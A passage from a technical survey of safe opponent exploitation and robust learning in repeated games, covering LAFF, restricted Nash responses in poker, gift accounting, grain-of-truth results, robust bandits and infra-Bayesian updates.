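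LAFF tries its experts in descending order of potential:

| Stage | Expert | Target payoff in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional Follower | 1 |
| 2 | Bully Leader | 1 |
| 3 | Conditional Follower | 0.625 |
| 4 | Egalitarian Leader | 0.625 |
| 5 | Conditional Follower | 0.25 |
| 6 | Conditional Maximin | none |

The Conditional Follower uses Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, to find a best response. The Bully Leader insists on the enforceable agreement that is best for the agent, while the Egalitarian Leader insists on the fair one. The Conditional Maximin expert plays the maxmin strategy. At regular intervals, LAFF compares the current expert's average payoff with its target and moves to the next stage if the average falls short by more than an allowance for chance, which shrinks over time.

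Two of these experts also test for exploitation. If the Conditional Follower's average falls clearly below a fairness threshold, it stops giving its best response and plays like the Egalitarian Leader. The Conditional Maximin expert does the same if the counterpart earns more than its egalitarian share.

Against a counterpart that always pushes in Chicken, the Conditional Follower can get at most 0.25, so with a threshold of 0.625 it starts taking turns, pushing in half the rounds even though the counterpart is pushing too. The counterpart's average payoff drops from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the 0.625 it would get by cooperating. The agent's own average drops from 0.25 to 0.125. LAFF keeps moving through the later stages but eventually settles into the same pattern.

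DiGiovanni and Tewari prove a theorem that gives two guarantees, both with high probability. First, LAFF's regret grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The benchmark for regret depends on the class of counterpart: the best-response payoff for bounded-memory counterparts, the best enforceable agreement they would accept for followers, and the security value for adversarial counterparts. Second, when an enforceable egalitarian solution exists, a bounded-memory counterpart that tries to exploit LAFF can't average more than its egalitarian share in the long run.

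The first part excludes the counterparts that LAFF punishes. Its regret bound applies to bounded-memory counterparts only if they let the agent reach its fairness threshold, and to adversarial counterparts only if they earn somewhat less than their egalitarian share against the maxmin strategy. LAFF therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum payoff against every counterpart. The second part doesn't cover bullies that adapt over time.

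### What punishment costs

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in a round-robin tournament against seven other algorithms, with 11 games, 50 trials of each pairing and 200,000 rounds per trial. One opponent, called Bully, always insisted on the agreement that suited it best. Averaged over the two player positions, the results were:

| Agent | Agent's payoff against Bully | Bully's payoff | Agent's payoff against its copy |
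|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.655 | 0.880 | 0.785 |
| S++ | 0.630 | 0.815 | 0.755 |
| LAFF | 0.520 | 0.610 | 0.755 |
| Bully | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.460 |

Against Bully, LAFF earned 0.11 less than S++ did, but it reduced Bully's payoff by about 0.2, which was enough to remove the incentive to bully. Someone who knew the other side would use LAFF did best by choosing LAFF too, whereas the best choice against Q-learning was Bully. In a simulated population where more successful algorithms spread, LAFF took over completely on average.

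These results are encouraging but depend on some favourable choices. The population simulation scored each algorithm by its average payoff in the worse of the two player positions, which penalises an algorithm that does well only in the position where it can bully its counterpart. LAFF also kept accumulating regret in three games against counterparts that weren't exploiting it, perhaps because its tests for switching experts were badly tuned for those games. LAFF isn't especially fair itself. Against Q-learning, which follows any leader, it averaged 0.87 while its counterpart averaged 0.685.

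Punishment makes sense only if it changes what counterparts do. Suppose a fraction q of counterparts in Chicken always push, while the rest push only if it benefits them. An agent known to yield gets 0.25 from all of them. An agent known to insist on taking turns gets 0.125 from the stubborn ones and 0.625 from the others. Insisting is better on average as long as q is below 3/4, so it can be worthwhile even when most counterparts are stubborn. But if counterparts can't see or understand the agent's rule, they have no reason to stop pushing, and punishing them lowers the agent's payoff without deterring anyone.

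Agents can lose as much from having different ideas of fairness as from bullying. For example, two partners might have to choose between a project that gives one of them 1 and the other 6, and a project that gives them 2 each. If they disagree, they get nothing. One believes in maximizing the total and the other in equal gains, so each regards the other's proposal as unfair. If both punish unfairness, neither project goes ahead. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed fairness threshold can prevent cooperation in this way. A lower threshold would allow more agreements, including more unfair ones.

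### Whether safety should include non-exploitability

A good argument for including non-exploitability in a definition of safety is that an agent's rule helps determine how its counterparts behave, whereas a payoff floor takes their behaviour as given. If everyone knows that the agent will settle for its security value, many counterparts that would otherwise have cooperated will offer it no more than that.

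But the two requirements can conflict, as they do in Chicken. Against a counterpart that always pushes, the agent's average payoff is exactly a quarter of the counterpart's, however the agent plays. It can keep its floor of 0.25 only if the counterpart gets the full 1. To hold the counterpart to 0.625, the agent must accept an average of about 0.156, so it needs a safety margin of about 0.094 a round. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the loss from taking a chance on cooperation became negligible over a long game, but in Chicken a counterpart that keeps pushing can impose a loss in every round.

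It therefore seems better to keep non-exploitability as a separate requirement, with a stated limit on how far below the floor an agent may go to enforce it. The right limit depends on how bad a clash would be. If both players lost 1,000 when they pushed at the same time, the agent could still deter a committed pusher by pushing about once in 2,700 rounds, but its average payoff would fall from 0.25 to about −0.12. For an agent that couldn't survive even one clash, yielding is the safer rule, even though counterparts can exploit it.

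## Earning more than the security value in zero-sum games

In Chicken, an agent can't both guarantee its security value and limit the payoff of a counterpart that never yields, because both players lose when they clash. In a two-player zero-sum game it can do both, since every point the counterpart loses goes to the agent. There are also no gains from cooperation to miss. By playing cautiously, a maxmin agent gives up the extra payoff it could have won from counterparts that play badly.

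In rock-paper-scissors, the winner takes 1 point from the loser and a tie scores 0. The security value is 0, and the maxmin strategy plays each action with probability 1/3. It averages 0 against every opponent, even one that always plays Rock, which a player could beat every round by playing Paper. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) ran tournaments among 25 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, and the program that chose at random finished 20th.

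### Strategies within a safety margin

McCracken and Bowling define the set of strategies whose worst case stays within a safety margin ε of the security value v:

$$\text{SAFE}(\varepsilon) = \{x : \min_y u(x, y) \ge v - \varepsilon\}$$

SAFE(0) contains only maxmin strategies, and SAFE(ε) contains every strategy when ε is large enough. The agent picks the strategy in SAFE(ε) that earns the most against its model of the counterpart. This method applies the Hodges–Lehmann compromise to a game.

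Suppose the agent suspects that its counterpart always plays Rock. If it moves weight 0.1 from the uniform mix to Paper, it plays Paper with probability 0.4 and the other two with probability 0.3 each. It then gains 0.1 a round against constant Rock and risks 0.1 against Scissors. It can do twice as well with the same margin by taking the extra weight for Paper entirely from Scissors, the action that loses to Rock:

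| Rock, Paper, Scissors | Payoff against constant Rock | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33, 0.43, 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | −1 |

Up to a margin of 1/3, each point the agent risks adds 2 points of profit. Beyond that margin the agent no longer plays Scissors, and each further point it risks adds only half a point.

The trade-off is worse in some games. In the coin-hiding game, an agent that favours one hand with probability 0.6 earns 0.2 if its prediction is right and loses 0.2 if it is wrong. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy can do better than this one-for-one trade-off. An agent that misses at most 1 − λ of the available payoff when its prediction is right must risk missing at least 1 + λ when it is wrong.

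### Restricted Nash response

Finding the best strategy in SAFE(ε) was impractical for games of even moderate size when Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed an easier calculation. The agent supposes that its counterpart follows a model m with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most. It then solves this modified zero-sum game:

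$$\max_x \big[\, p\, u(x, m) + (1-p) \min_y u(x, y) \,\big]$$

The solution is a restricted Nash response. The formula is the epsilon-contamination rule with ε = 1 − p, so a robust Bayesian whose best guess was the model would choose the same strategy.

Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response earns as much against the model as any strategy can at its level of risk. Risk, which poker researchers call exploitability, is how far a strategy's worst-case payoff falls below the security value. A strategy that earned more against the model with no more risk would score higher in the formula. Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore moves the agent along the trade-off curve from a maxmin strategy to a best response.

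The agent's strategy can change abruptly as p increases. Against constant Rock, the agent plays the uniform mix when p is below 1/3, switches to the third row of the table between 1/3 and 2/3, and plays only Paper above 2/3. An agent that wants a margin of exactly 0.1 has to set the floor directly. Poker has far more decision points, and its curve has many more usable settings.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, where they measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player that folds every hand loses 750 on this scale. They built responses to several poker programs, choosing p so that each restricted response had a risk of about 100. One of the programs, A60, was badly flawed. CFR5 was close to equilibrium:

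| Strategy | Against A60 | Against A80, another flawed program | Against CFR5 | Average against all eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −620 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −22 | −45 | 78 |
| CFR5 | 93 | 41 | 0 | 56 |

The restricted response gave up nearly three-quarters of the profit available from A60, but still won six times as much from it as CFR5 did. Small errors in the model also reduced its winnings less. Two of the programs differed only in how long the same algorithm had run. A best response to one beat the other by 75, but would have won by 106 if it had been based on the correct model. A restricted response won by 105 in the same test, compared with 111 using the correct model. The researchers had calculated the risk of 100 in a simplified game that treated many hands as identical, so it was only a target.

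The first units of risk usually bring the largest gains. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) examined a counterpart that called too often in Leduc hold'em, a much smaller poker game. A restricted response with p = 0.5 captured 46 percent of the best response's gain at 6 percent of its risk. Tossing a coin between equilibrium play and a best response is much less efficient. With the same value of p and the same method of modelling counterparts, Li and Huang found that such a mixture could risk 2.04 chips a hand, compared with 0.15 for a restricted response. The rock-paper-scissors agent faced a small version of this choice when it decided which moves to play less often so that it could play Paper more.

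### Gifts and winnings in expectation

An agent that uses a margin of ε in every round could lose ε in every round to a hostile counterpart. To protect its total over a whole match, it has to adjust the margin as it plays.

Gambling only past winnings is unsafe. Suppose an agent plays the uniform mix in the first round of rock-paper-scissors and, if it wins, stakes the point by playing Paper in the second. An opponent that knows this rule will answer with Scissors. The agent's expected payoff in the first round is 0, and it wins that round a third of the time, so its expected total over the two rounds is −1/3. The agent won the point by luck, and if it had kept to the uniform mix, an equally likely loss would have balanced that win.

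McCracken and Bowling's algorithm avoids most of this problem by counting expected winnings. After each round, it takes the counterpart's actual move, averages the payoff over the agent's own randomisation, and adds any excess over the security value to the margin or subtracts any shortfall. It also adds a small allowance that shrinks over time, such as 1/t in round t, so that the agent has something to risk at the start. A perfect adversary can take the whole allowance, about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, but the average loss per round still shrinks to zero.

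In the tournaments, McCracken and Bowling added this safeguard to each of the 24 programs that tried to predict their opponents. Fifteen scored significantly higher and none scored significantly lower. All 24 finished above zero, including five that had lost points overall without it. The weakest predictors gained the most, because they had most often acted on wrong models.

*Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) studies agents that must secure the full value of a fixed-length match. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no agent could benefit from a model of its opponent under such a guarantee, but then disproved this. Safe exploitation depends on gifts. An opponent's strategy is a gift if some equilibrium strategy of the agent earns more than the security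 value against it. The agent can collect that surplus without risk and stake it later.

Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every action earns exactly 0 against the uniform mix. An agent with a strict guarantee can therefore never profit from an opponent who always plays Rock. Kuhn poker does have gifts. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a three-card deck, and either may then bet one more chip. Calling a bet with the lowest card is a gift, because the caller is certain to lose an extra chip.

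Let k be the agent's accumulated gifts, starting at 0. In each round the agent chooses a strategy x_t from SAFE(k_t), and after seeing the counterpart's move b_t it updates:

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t, b_t) - v$$

The agent never risks more than k_t, so k can't fall below zero. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, b_t) = Tv + k_{T+1} \ge Tv$$

The expected total is thus at least T times the security value, whatever the counterpart does. Roman and colleagues used similar accounting to decide how much an agent can risk by cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In poker, the agent sees only part of the counterpart's plan, so it counts only the smallest gift consistent with the cards and actions it observed.

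Ganzfried and Sandholm compared several ways of spending gifts in Kuhn poker. One agent staked its accumulated gifts continuously. Another waited until it could afford a full best response, and a third saved its exploitation for the end of the match. Jeary and Turrini report that the third did badly against a counterpart that began at random and then switched to a best response. They found the same weakness when they tested adapted versions of all three in a Kuhn game with four bet sizes, over matches of 1,000 hands. The agent moved first, which is a disadvantage, so its security value was about −0.056 chips a hand:

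| Agent | Against random play | Against 100 random hands, then best responses |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium throughout | 0.239 | −0.018 |
| Saves exploitation for the end | 0.321 | −0.029 |
| Waits to afford a best response | 0.445 | −0.007 |
| Stakes gifts continuously | 0.583 | 0.002 |

An agent that continuously staked the gifts it received more than doubled the profit against a random player and kept its average payoff well above the guaranteed minimum when the opponent turned hostile. But random players give away a lot. Against an opponent that strayed only slightly from equilibrium, the agent improved its payoff from −0.027 to −0.010, and against a near-equilibrium player it gained nothing.

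### Floors in games too large to solve

In full-scale poker nobody can compute an exact equilibrium, so an agent usually has no strategy in SAFE(0). Jeary and Turrini replace the security value with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent starts from. The agent measures gifts against this lower baseline, and its expected payoff never falls below it.

This makes the guarantee usable but sometimes very weak. One of their agents had learned its strategy in a version of the game with a single bet size. In the four-size game its floor was −0.297, far below the security value of −0.056. Against a near-equilibrium opponent it still averaged −0.077, so the accounting could credit it with up to 0.22 a hand in "gifts" from a player that had made almost no mistakes. The agent earned more than it would have by keeping to its starting strategy, but part of what it risked was worst-case payoff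 that a better strategy would have guaranteed.

Strong poker programs also recalculate their strategies during play, but only for the part of the game they have reached. This is risky when cards are hidden, because an opponent can decide earlier in the hand whether to enter that part, based on its cards. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* describes a search method that moves smoothly between safe play and exploitation, with a proven upper limit on risk.

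*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that the traditional safety requirement is too strict for such complex games. It proposes adaptation safety instead, which requires only that the agent be no more exposed than if it hadn't tried to exploit anyone. In tests on popular poker games, the resulting program had less risk and earned more from weak opponents than earlier methods. But this guarantee, like Jeary and Turrini's floor, depends on how good the agent was before it adapted.

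### Learning about a counterpart while keeping the floor

A safety margin limits the damage from a wrong model of the opponent, but the agent earns nothing extra unless its model is at least roughly right. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that a popular Bayesian method can fail to identify an opponent's strategy even when that strategy is fixed, however long the match. The method draws a few candidate strategies in advance and weights them by how well they explain the observed play.

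In his example, the opponent plays rock-paper-scissors uniformly and the candidates are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their average is the true strategy, but as evidence accumulates the method puts all its weight on the first. An agent that trusted this model would always play Scissors, expecting to gain 0.2 a round. It would gain nothing on average and expose itself to a loss of 1.

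Ganzfried's replacement searches over all strategies for the one that best fits the prior and the observations. The search is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also global. The model converges to the opponent's true strategy if different strategies produce different observations and play keeps reaching the relevant decisions.

Another approach is to keep a set of possible opponent strategies instead of a single estimate. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* uses a set that contains the opponent's true strategy with high probability, so the expected payoff also stays above the security value with high probability. As with a credal set, this guarantee depends on the set containing the truth.

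Li and Huang remove that dependence. Their agent proposes a restricted response, calculates the complete strategy's worst case in the original game, and plays that strategy only if the risk is within a fixed budget. With a bad model, the agent can miss a chance to gain, but the guarantee still holds. In Leduc hold'em, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the agent gained an average of 0.209 a hand from 24 flawed opponents, while a perfectly informed best response would have gained 1.169. Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents across three games, and all of them met the guarantee within numerical tolerance. Without the budget, the same agent lost 1.79 chips a hand to one of those opponents.

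However, the budget applies to every hand, so it would allow an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands, while Ganzfried and Sandholm's accounting would allow none. Li and Huang's agent also learned slowly. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent requires about 1,000 observations, and a match of 800 hands provided only tens of observations for each type of situation. Against 12 opponents that made slight errors in many places, the agent found something to exploit in one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000.

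Poker adds a further difficulty because a player who folds doesn't show its cards. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, notes that two opponents can fold equally often overall while one folds more of its weak hands and the other more of its strong ones. The agent should respond to them differently, but it can't tell them apart by passive observation. It has to play on until the cards are shown. It then learns how often each type of hand continues, and can subtract to find how often that type folds.

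These probes cost something, so Guo asks how much an agent can learn within its margin. The safe observation capacity of a decision is the highest rate at which the agent can steer play towards it while keeping its floor. Under certain conditions, the number of hands needed to estimate the counterpart's behaviour there is proportional, ignoring logarithmic factors, to

$$\frac{1}{\kappa \, \pi \, h^2}$$

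Here κ is the capacity, π is the counterpart's own probability of reaching the decision and not folding, and h is the permitted error. Guo proves that no agent with the same floor can learn substantially faster under these conditions. Capacity rises with the margin, but more and more slowly. If the agent would never reach the decision with a margin of zero, halving a small margin doubles the number of hands needed.

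Guo tested the method in a simplified hold'em endgame against an opponent that folded too often after the last card. With a million hands and a margin of 0.5 chips a hand, an agent that used only public actions could guarantee a gain of 0.485 a hand over its starting strategy. Probing raised the guaranteed gain to 0.692 and the actual gain from 0.688 to 0.810, close to the maximum of 0.828. With a margin of 0.1, probing raised the guaranteed gain only from 0.174 to 0.271. A small margin therefore reduces profit partly by slowing down learning. The estimates assume that the opponent never changes its strategy and that the agent knows the game's chance probabilities, but the payoff floor holds even if the opponent adapts.

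### General-sum games, several players and unknown payoffs

Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, extend the idea beyond zero-sum games. Their method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, combines a prediction of the counterpart's play, the agent's confidence in that prediction, and a safety margin. In Chicken, for example, an agent willing to risk falling 0.05 below its floor of 0.25 can push with probability 0.2. If it correctly predicts that the counterpart will yield, it earns 0.6 instead of 0.5.

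A margin can also let the agent influence a selfish counterpart that knows the agent's strategy. In Chicken, a margin of about 0.17 lets the agent push just over two-thirds of the time. If the agent has judged the counterpart's payoffs correctly, the counterpart then does best to yield, and the agent earns about 0.83.

With more than two players, even an equilibrium strategy may provide little protection. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 point. If all three toss fair coins, nobody can gain by changing strategy and everyone averages 0. But if the other two secretly agree to always match each other, an agent that tosses a coin averages −1, and no other strategy guarantees more. The most it can guarantee is therefore 1 point less than its equilibrium payoff. An agent that measured gifts from −1 would count ordinary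 independent play as a gift of 1 point a round and could risk losing all of it.

*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends restricted Nash responses to games with several opponents by giving each opponent its own probability of following the agent's model of it instead of playing the worst strategy for the agent. Jeary and Turrini suggest guaranteeing the agent at least the worst-case payoff of its starting strategy, but note that researchers still disagree about which strategy is optimal even in very small games with several players.

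All these calculations also require the agent to know its own payoffs. If each entry in its payoff table may be wrong by up to η, a strategy that seems to stay within ε of the security value may fall short by as much as ε + 2η, because the security value and the strategy's worst case may each be off by η. This may not matter much in a single round, but an agent that stakes gifts can accumulate these errors over a long match. If it overvalues every round by 0.01, after 1,000 rounds it will have counted 10 points of gifts that it never received, and it may stake them all.

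## Learning with sets of probabilities

Most of the poker agents in the previous section assumed that their opponent played a fixed strategy. This assumption fails when the opponent is also learning, and an ordinary Bayesian agent can then earn less than its security value. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose Left or Right in every round, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Either can guarantee an average of 0.5 by tossing a coin. Instead, each assumes that the other draws every move from one fixed distribution, updates by Bayes' rule, and plays the side that the other seems more likely to choose. Alice starts as if she had seen Bob play Left once and Right 1.5 times, and Bob starts as if he had seen Alice play Left 1.5 times and Right once.

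| Round | Alice's tally of Bob (Left, Right) | Alice plays | Bob's tally of Alice (Left, Right) | Bob plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.5 | Right | 1.5, 1 | Left |
| 2 | 2, 1.5 | Left | 1.5, 2 | Right |
| 3 | 2, 2.5 | Right | 2.5, 2 | Left |

The two never match. As the tallies grow, each becomes almost certain that the other is choosing at random with equal odds, and so expects to earn about 0.5 a round while earning 0. Both update correctly, but each started with zero probability on a player who reacts, and no amount of data can raise a probability of zero.

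### Realizability and the grain of truth

Learning theorists call the missing condition realizability, which means that the true environment must be among the hypotheses the agent considers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theorem that Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993. If every player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do, Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict one another and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. That positive probability, however small, is the "grain of truth". It also protects the payoff floor in the long run, because no player in a Nash equilibrium earns less than its security value.

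Some sets of hypotheses do contain a grain of truth. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or forever, and that defect permanently once the other player defects. Once a player facing such a strategy has defected, it has no reason to cooperate again, so its best reply is to cooperate up to some round and then defect. That reply is among the strategies the other player considers. Two Bayesian players then either cooperate forever or both defect forever after some finite time, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains.

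Enlarging one agent's set can make the other agent's set too small. If Alice added "Bob alternates" to her list in the matching game, her own play would change to something that Bob's list leaves out. More generally, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, a strategy that learns to do well against every member of a class may be too complicated to belong to the class. So if Bob learns to do well against a class that includes Alice's strategy, his own strategy may fall outside the class, and Alice's assumption that it falls inside would then be false. Nachbar, and separately Foster and Young, proved that no class with a grain of truth can have certain combinations of desirable properties.

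Wyeth and colleagues nevertheless construct a very large class that works. It contains every computable strategy, along with the best replies of Bayesian players who consider the whole class. The players consult a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that predicts what programs will do, including programs that consult it. No ordinary program could make such predictions reliably, because another program could look up the prediction of its own behaviour and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random where necessary. A real computer can approximate the oracle's answers more and more closely, but cannot determine how close its approximation is.

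*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), an earlier version of this work, calls the solution purely theoretical. It also shows that a Bayesian agent with a grain of truth may still play badly if it doesn't know the rules of the game. Players can avoid this by Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting on it for a while. Kosoy and Pathak still consider finding a general and natural class an open problem. In practice, an agent shouldn't count on having a complete model of a counterpart that runs similar software or can predict the agent's moves.

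### Hypotheses that leave gaps

The usual alternative is an agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the agent with the best strategy in some class. Such guarantees are hard to get. In bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and learns about each by trying it, regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies in the class, so the guarantee is useless when the class is large.

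Kosoy and her co-author Alexander Appel keep the hypotheses but let each one describe only part of the world, while an adversary decides the rest. In one example from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), an AI system manages investments while rival traders study its past behaviour and try to profit from it. The system might learn stable facts about prices without ever modelling the rivals.

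In a smaller example, an agent buys every day from a seller in either the North or the South market. Delivery is worth 10 and being cheated is worth 0. Some sellers are bonded, so a court will force them to deliver, and the others are free to cheat. Each hypothesis gives the share of bonded sellers in each market and leaves the free sellers' behaviour open. If the true shares are 60 percent in the North and 40 percent in the South, the worst-case values are 6 and 4.

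In the general problem, each hypothesis h assigns to every arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. The agent knows the list of hypotheses H and the reward function r. The adversary first selects a true hypothesis h* from the list without revealing it. In each of T rounds:

1. The agent picks an arm x_t.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in h*(x_t), and may take the whole history into account.
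3. Chance draws an outcome y_t from that distribution, and the agent sees it.
4. The agent earns r(x_t, y_t).

The value of a hypothesis is the best worst-case payoff that an agent could secure if it knew the hypothesis was true:

$$V_h = \max_x \min_{P \in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x, y)]$$

Writing V* for the value of the true hypothesis, the agent's regret is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right]$$

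In the market example, V* is 6. The agent has low regret if it averages close to 6 a day, whatever the free sellers do.

This benchmark is easier to meet than the best response. Suppose free sellers in the South always deliver and those in the North always cheat, so that buying in the South earns 10 a day and buying in the North earns 6. An agent that always buys in the North has no regret by this measure, although its external regret is 4 a day because it would earn that much more in the South.

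The easier benchmark has the advantage of allowing cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which low external regret rules out. An agent that earns 3 a round by cooperating has no regret against a worst-case value of 1. The benchmark also makes some otherwise unlearnable problems learnable. Appel and Kosoy note that in certain problems with many steps, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that worst-case values avoid this obstacle.

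With only two markets, the agent could use any existing algorithm with low external regret, because the best market in hindsight pays at least V* a day on average. The theory of robust bandits becomes useful when the agent has too many arms to try them all, or infinitely many.

### Regret that grows with the square root of time

Kosoy illustrates the infinite case with traffic lights. A city sets the length of each light every day and wants to reduce drivers' waiting time. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. An ordinary bandit algorithm fails because the split has no fixed distribution. Standard algorithms for adversarial problems also fail, because drivers may change route abruptly when a light's length passes some threshold. The city can still learn the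 average total and choose the light lengths that minimize waiting under the worst split.

In such problems, Kosoy's algorithm keeps regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The proof needs four conditions:

- Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of an arm, and not the whole shape of the distribution.
- The restrictions are equations, such as "60 percent of sellers are bonded", and not inequalities, such as "at least 60 percent".
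- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't jump when the outcome changes slightly.
- A fixed number of unknown parameters describes all the hypotheses, and the equations are linear in them.

The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far and picks the one with the highest worst-case value. It then plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome allows it to narrow the set substantially. This makes the agent optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about everything that hypothesis leaves open. If the hypothesis is right, the agent earns at least what it expected, so payoffs that fall short are evidence against the hypothesis.

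Each hypothesis corresponds to a flat slice through the space of possible outcomes, and the regret bound also depends on how that slice meets the edge of the space. When the slice barely grazes the edge, a tiny error in estimating it can greatly change which outcomes seem possible, and the bound gets worse. Regret grows only with the logarithm of T when acting on a wrong and overly optimistic hypothesis always produces outcomes clearly different from the predicted ones.

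No algorithm can improve on the square root in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require it. The second condition matters because hypotheses that come arbitrarily close to being inequalities can force regret up to order T^((D−3)/(D−1)), as Kosoy shows with problems whose arms are directions in a D-dimensional space. With 21 dimensions the exponent is 0.9, so regret over a million rounds is about 250,000 points, compared with 1,000 under the square root, ignoring constants. This is a problem for a safe agent, which might hope to learn inequalities such as "at least 60 percent of strangers are reliable". Richer feedback can help. In the market example, the agent can see which sellers are bonded, so the hypothesis can be an equation about those sellers that leaves the rest unconstrained.

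Appel and Kosoy ask which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn, in the sense that its regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. Their answer depends on the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which roughly measures how much payoff the agent must give up, relative to hypotheses it can't yet distinguish from its current estimate at a precision of ε. If this loss falls at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can make good enough estimates, the set is learnable. If the loss falls more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the set.

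The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that makes money when the market's forecasts differ from what that hypothesis allows. Another bettor makes money when the market overestimates the agent's reward. The forecasts keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning. This means the forecasts can't stay badly wrong or overestimate the reward too much for long.

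This method improves two bounds. For linear robust bandits, regret now grows in proportion to the number of parameters describing the hypotheses, instead of its square. The other bound covers a task that the agent repeats in T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$$

The earlier bound grew with T^(2/3), so a hundred times as many episodes cut the average shortfall less than fivefold. Under the new bound, they cut it tenfold. The result requires finite numbers of states and actions, a fixed episode length and a limit on the total reward in an episode. The algorithm is also too slow to use in practice, although Kosoy and Pathak have found a fast one for a special case of the linear problem.

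Episodes suit an agent that negotiates, because a whole negotiation can be one episode and a complete plan for it can be one arm. The counterpart may remember earlier episodes and adapt to them, as long as its behaviour stays within what the true hypothesis allows.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The regret bounds cover total regret over many rounds, but an agent also needs a way to revise its beliefs partway through a plan. A robust Bayesian who updates each distribution separately may abandon a plan it was right to choose. Infra-Bayesianism, the wider theory that includes robust bandits, changes the update rule to prevent this.

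Its basic object is an affine measure, which combines a scaled probability distribution with an added constant. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write it as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a distribution over possible histories, λ is a scale and b is the constant, or offset. If f gives the agent's payoff in each history, the affine measure values it at

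$$a(f) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

An agent's beliefs are a set Ψ of these objects, and it values a plan by the lowest number that any of them gives. This is the lower expectation:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \inf_{a \in \Psi} a(f)$$

At the start, every scale can be 1 and every offset 0, which makes the agent an ordinary robust Bayesian. The difference appears when it learns something. Let L be 1 in histories that fit the observation and 0 in the others, and let g be the payoff of the agent's plan. The update is

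$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; (\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g])$$

The agent keeps only the part of the distribution that fits the observation, without rescaling it to sum to 1. It adds to the offset what the plan would have earned in the histories the observation ruled out.

Suppose the agent usually deals with regular customers, who are worth 20 a day, but sometimes meets a stranger. Trading with the stranger earns 10 if the stranger is reliable and 0 if hostile, while declining earns 4 if the stranger is reliable and 2 if hostile. The agent is considering two descriptions of the world and assigns no probabilities to them. In the first, it meets a stranger one day in ten, and strangers are hostile. In the second, it meets one every other day, and strangers are reliable.

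| Plan for strangers | First world | Second world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 18 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 | 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 | 15 |
| Decline | 18 + 0.1 × 2 = 18.2 | 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 | 12 |

The agent plans to trade. One morning it meets a stranger. If it updates each distribution separately, the stranger is certainly hostile in one world and certainly reliable in the other. The worst case is now 0 for trading and 2 for declining, so the agent declines. Since it would do this on every such day, it ends up following the plan with a worst case of 12.

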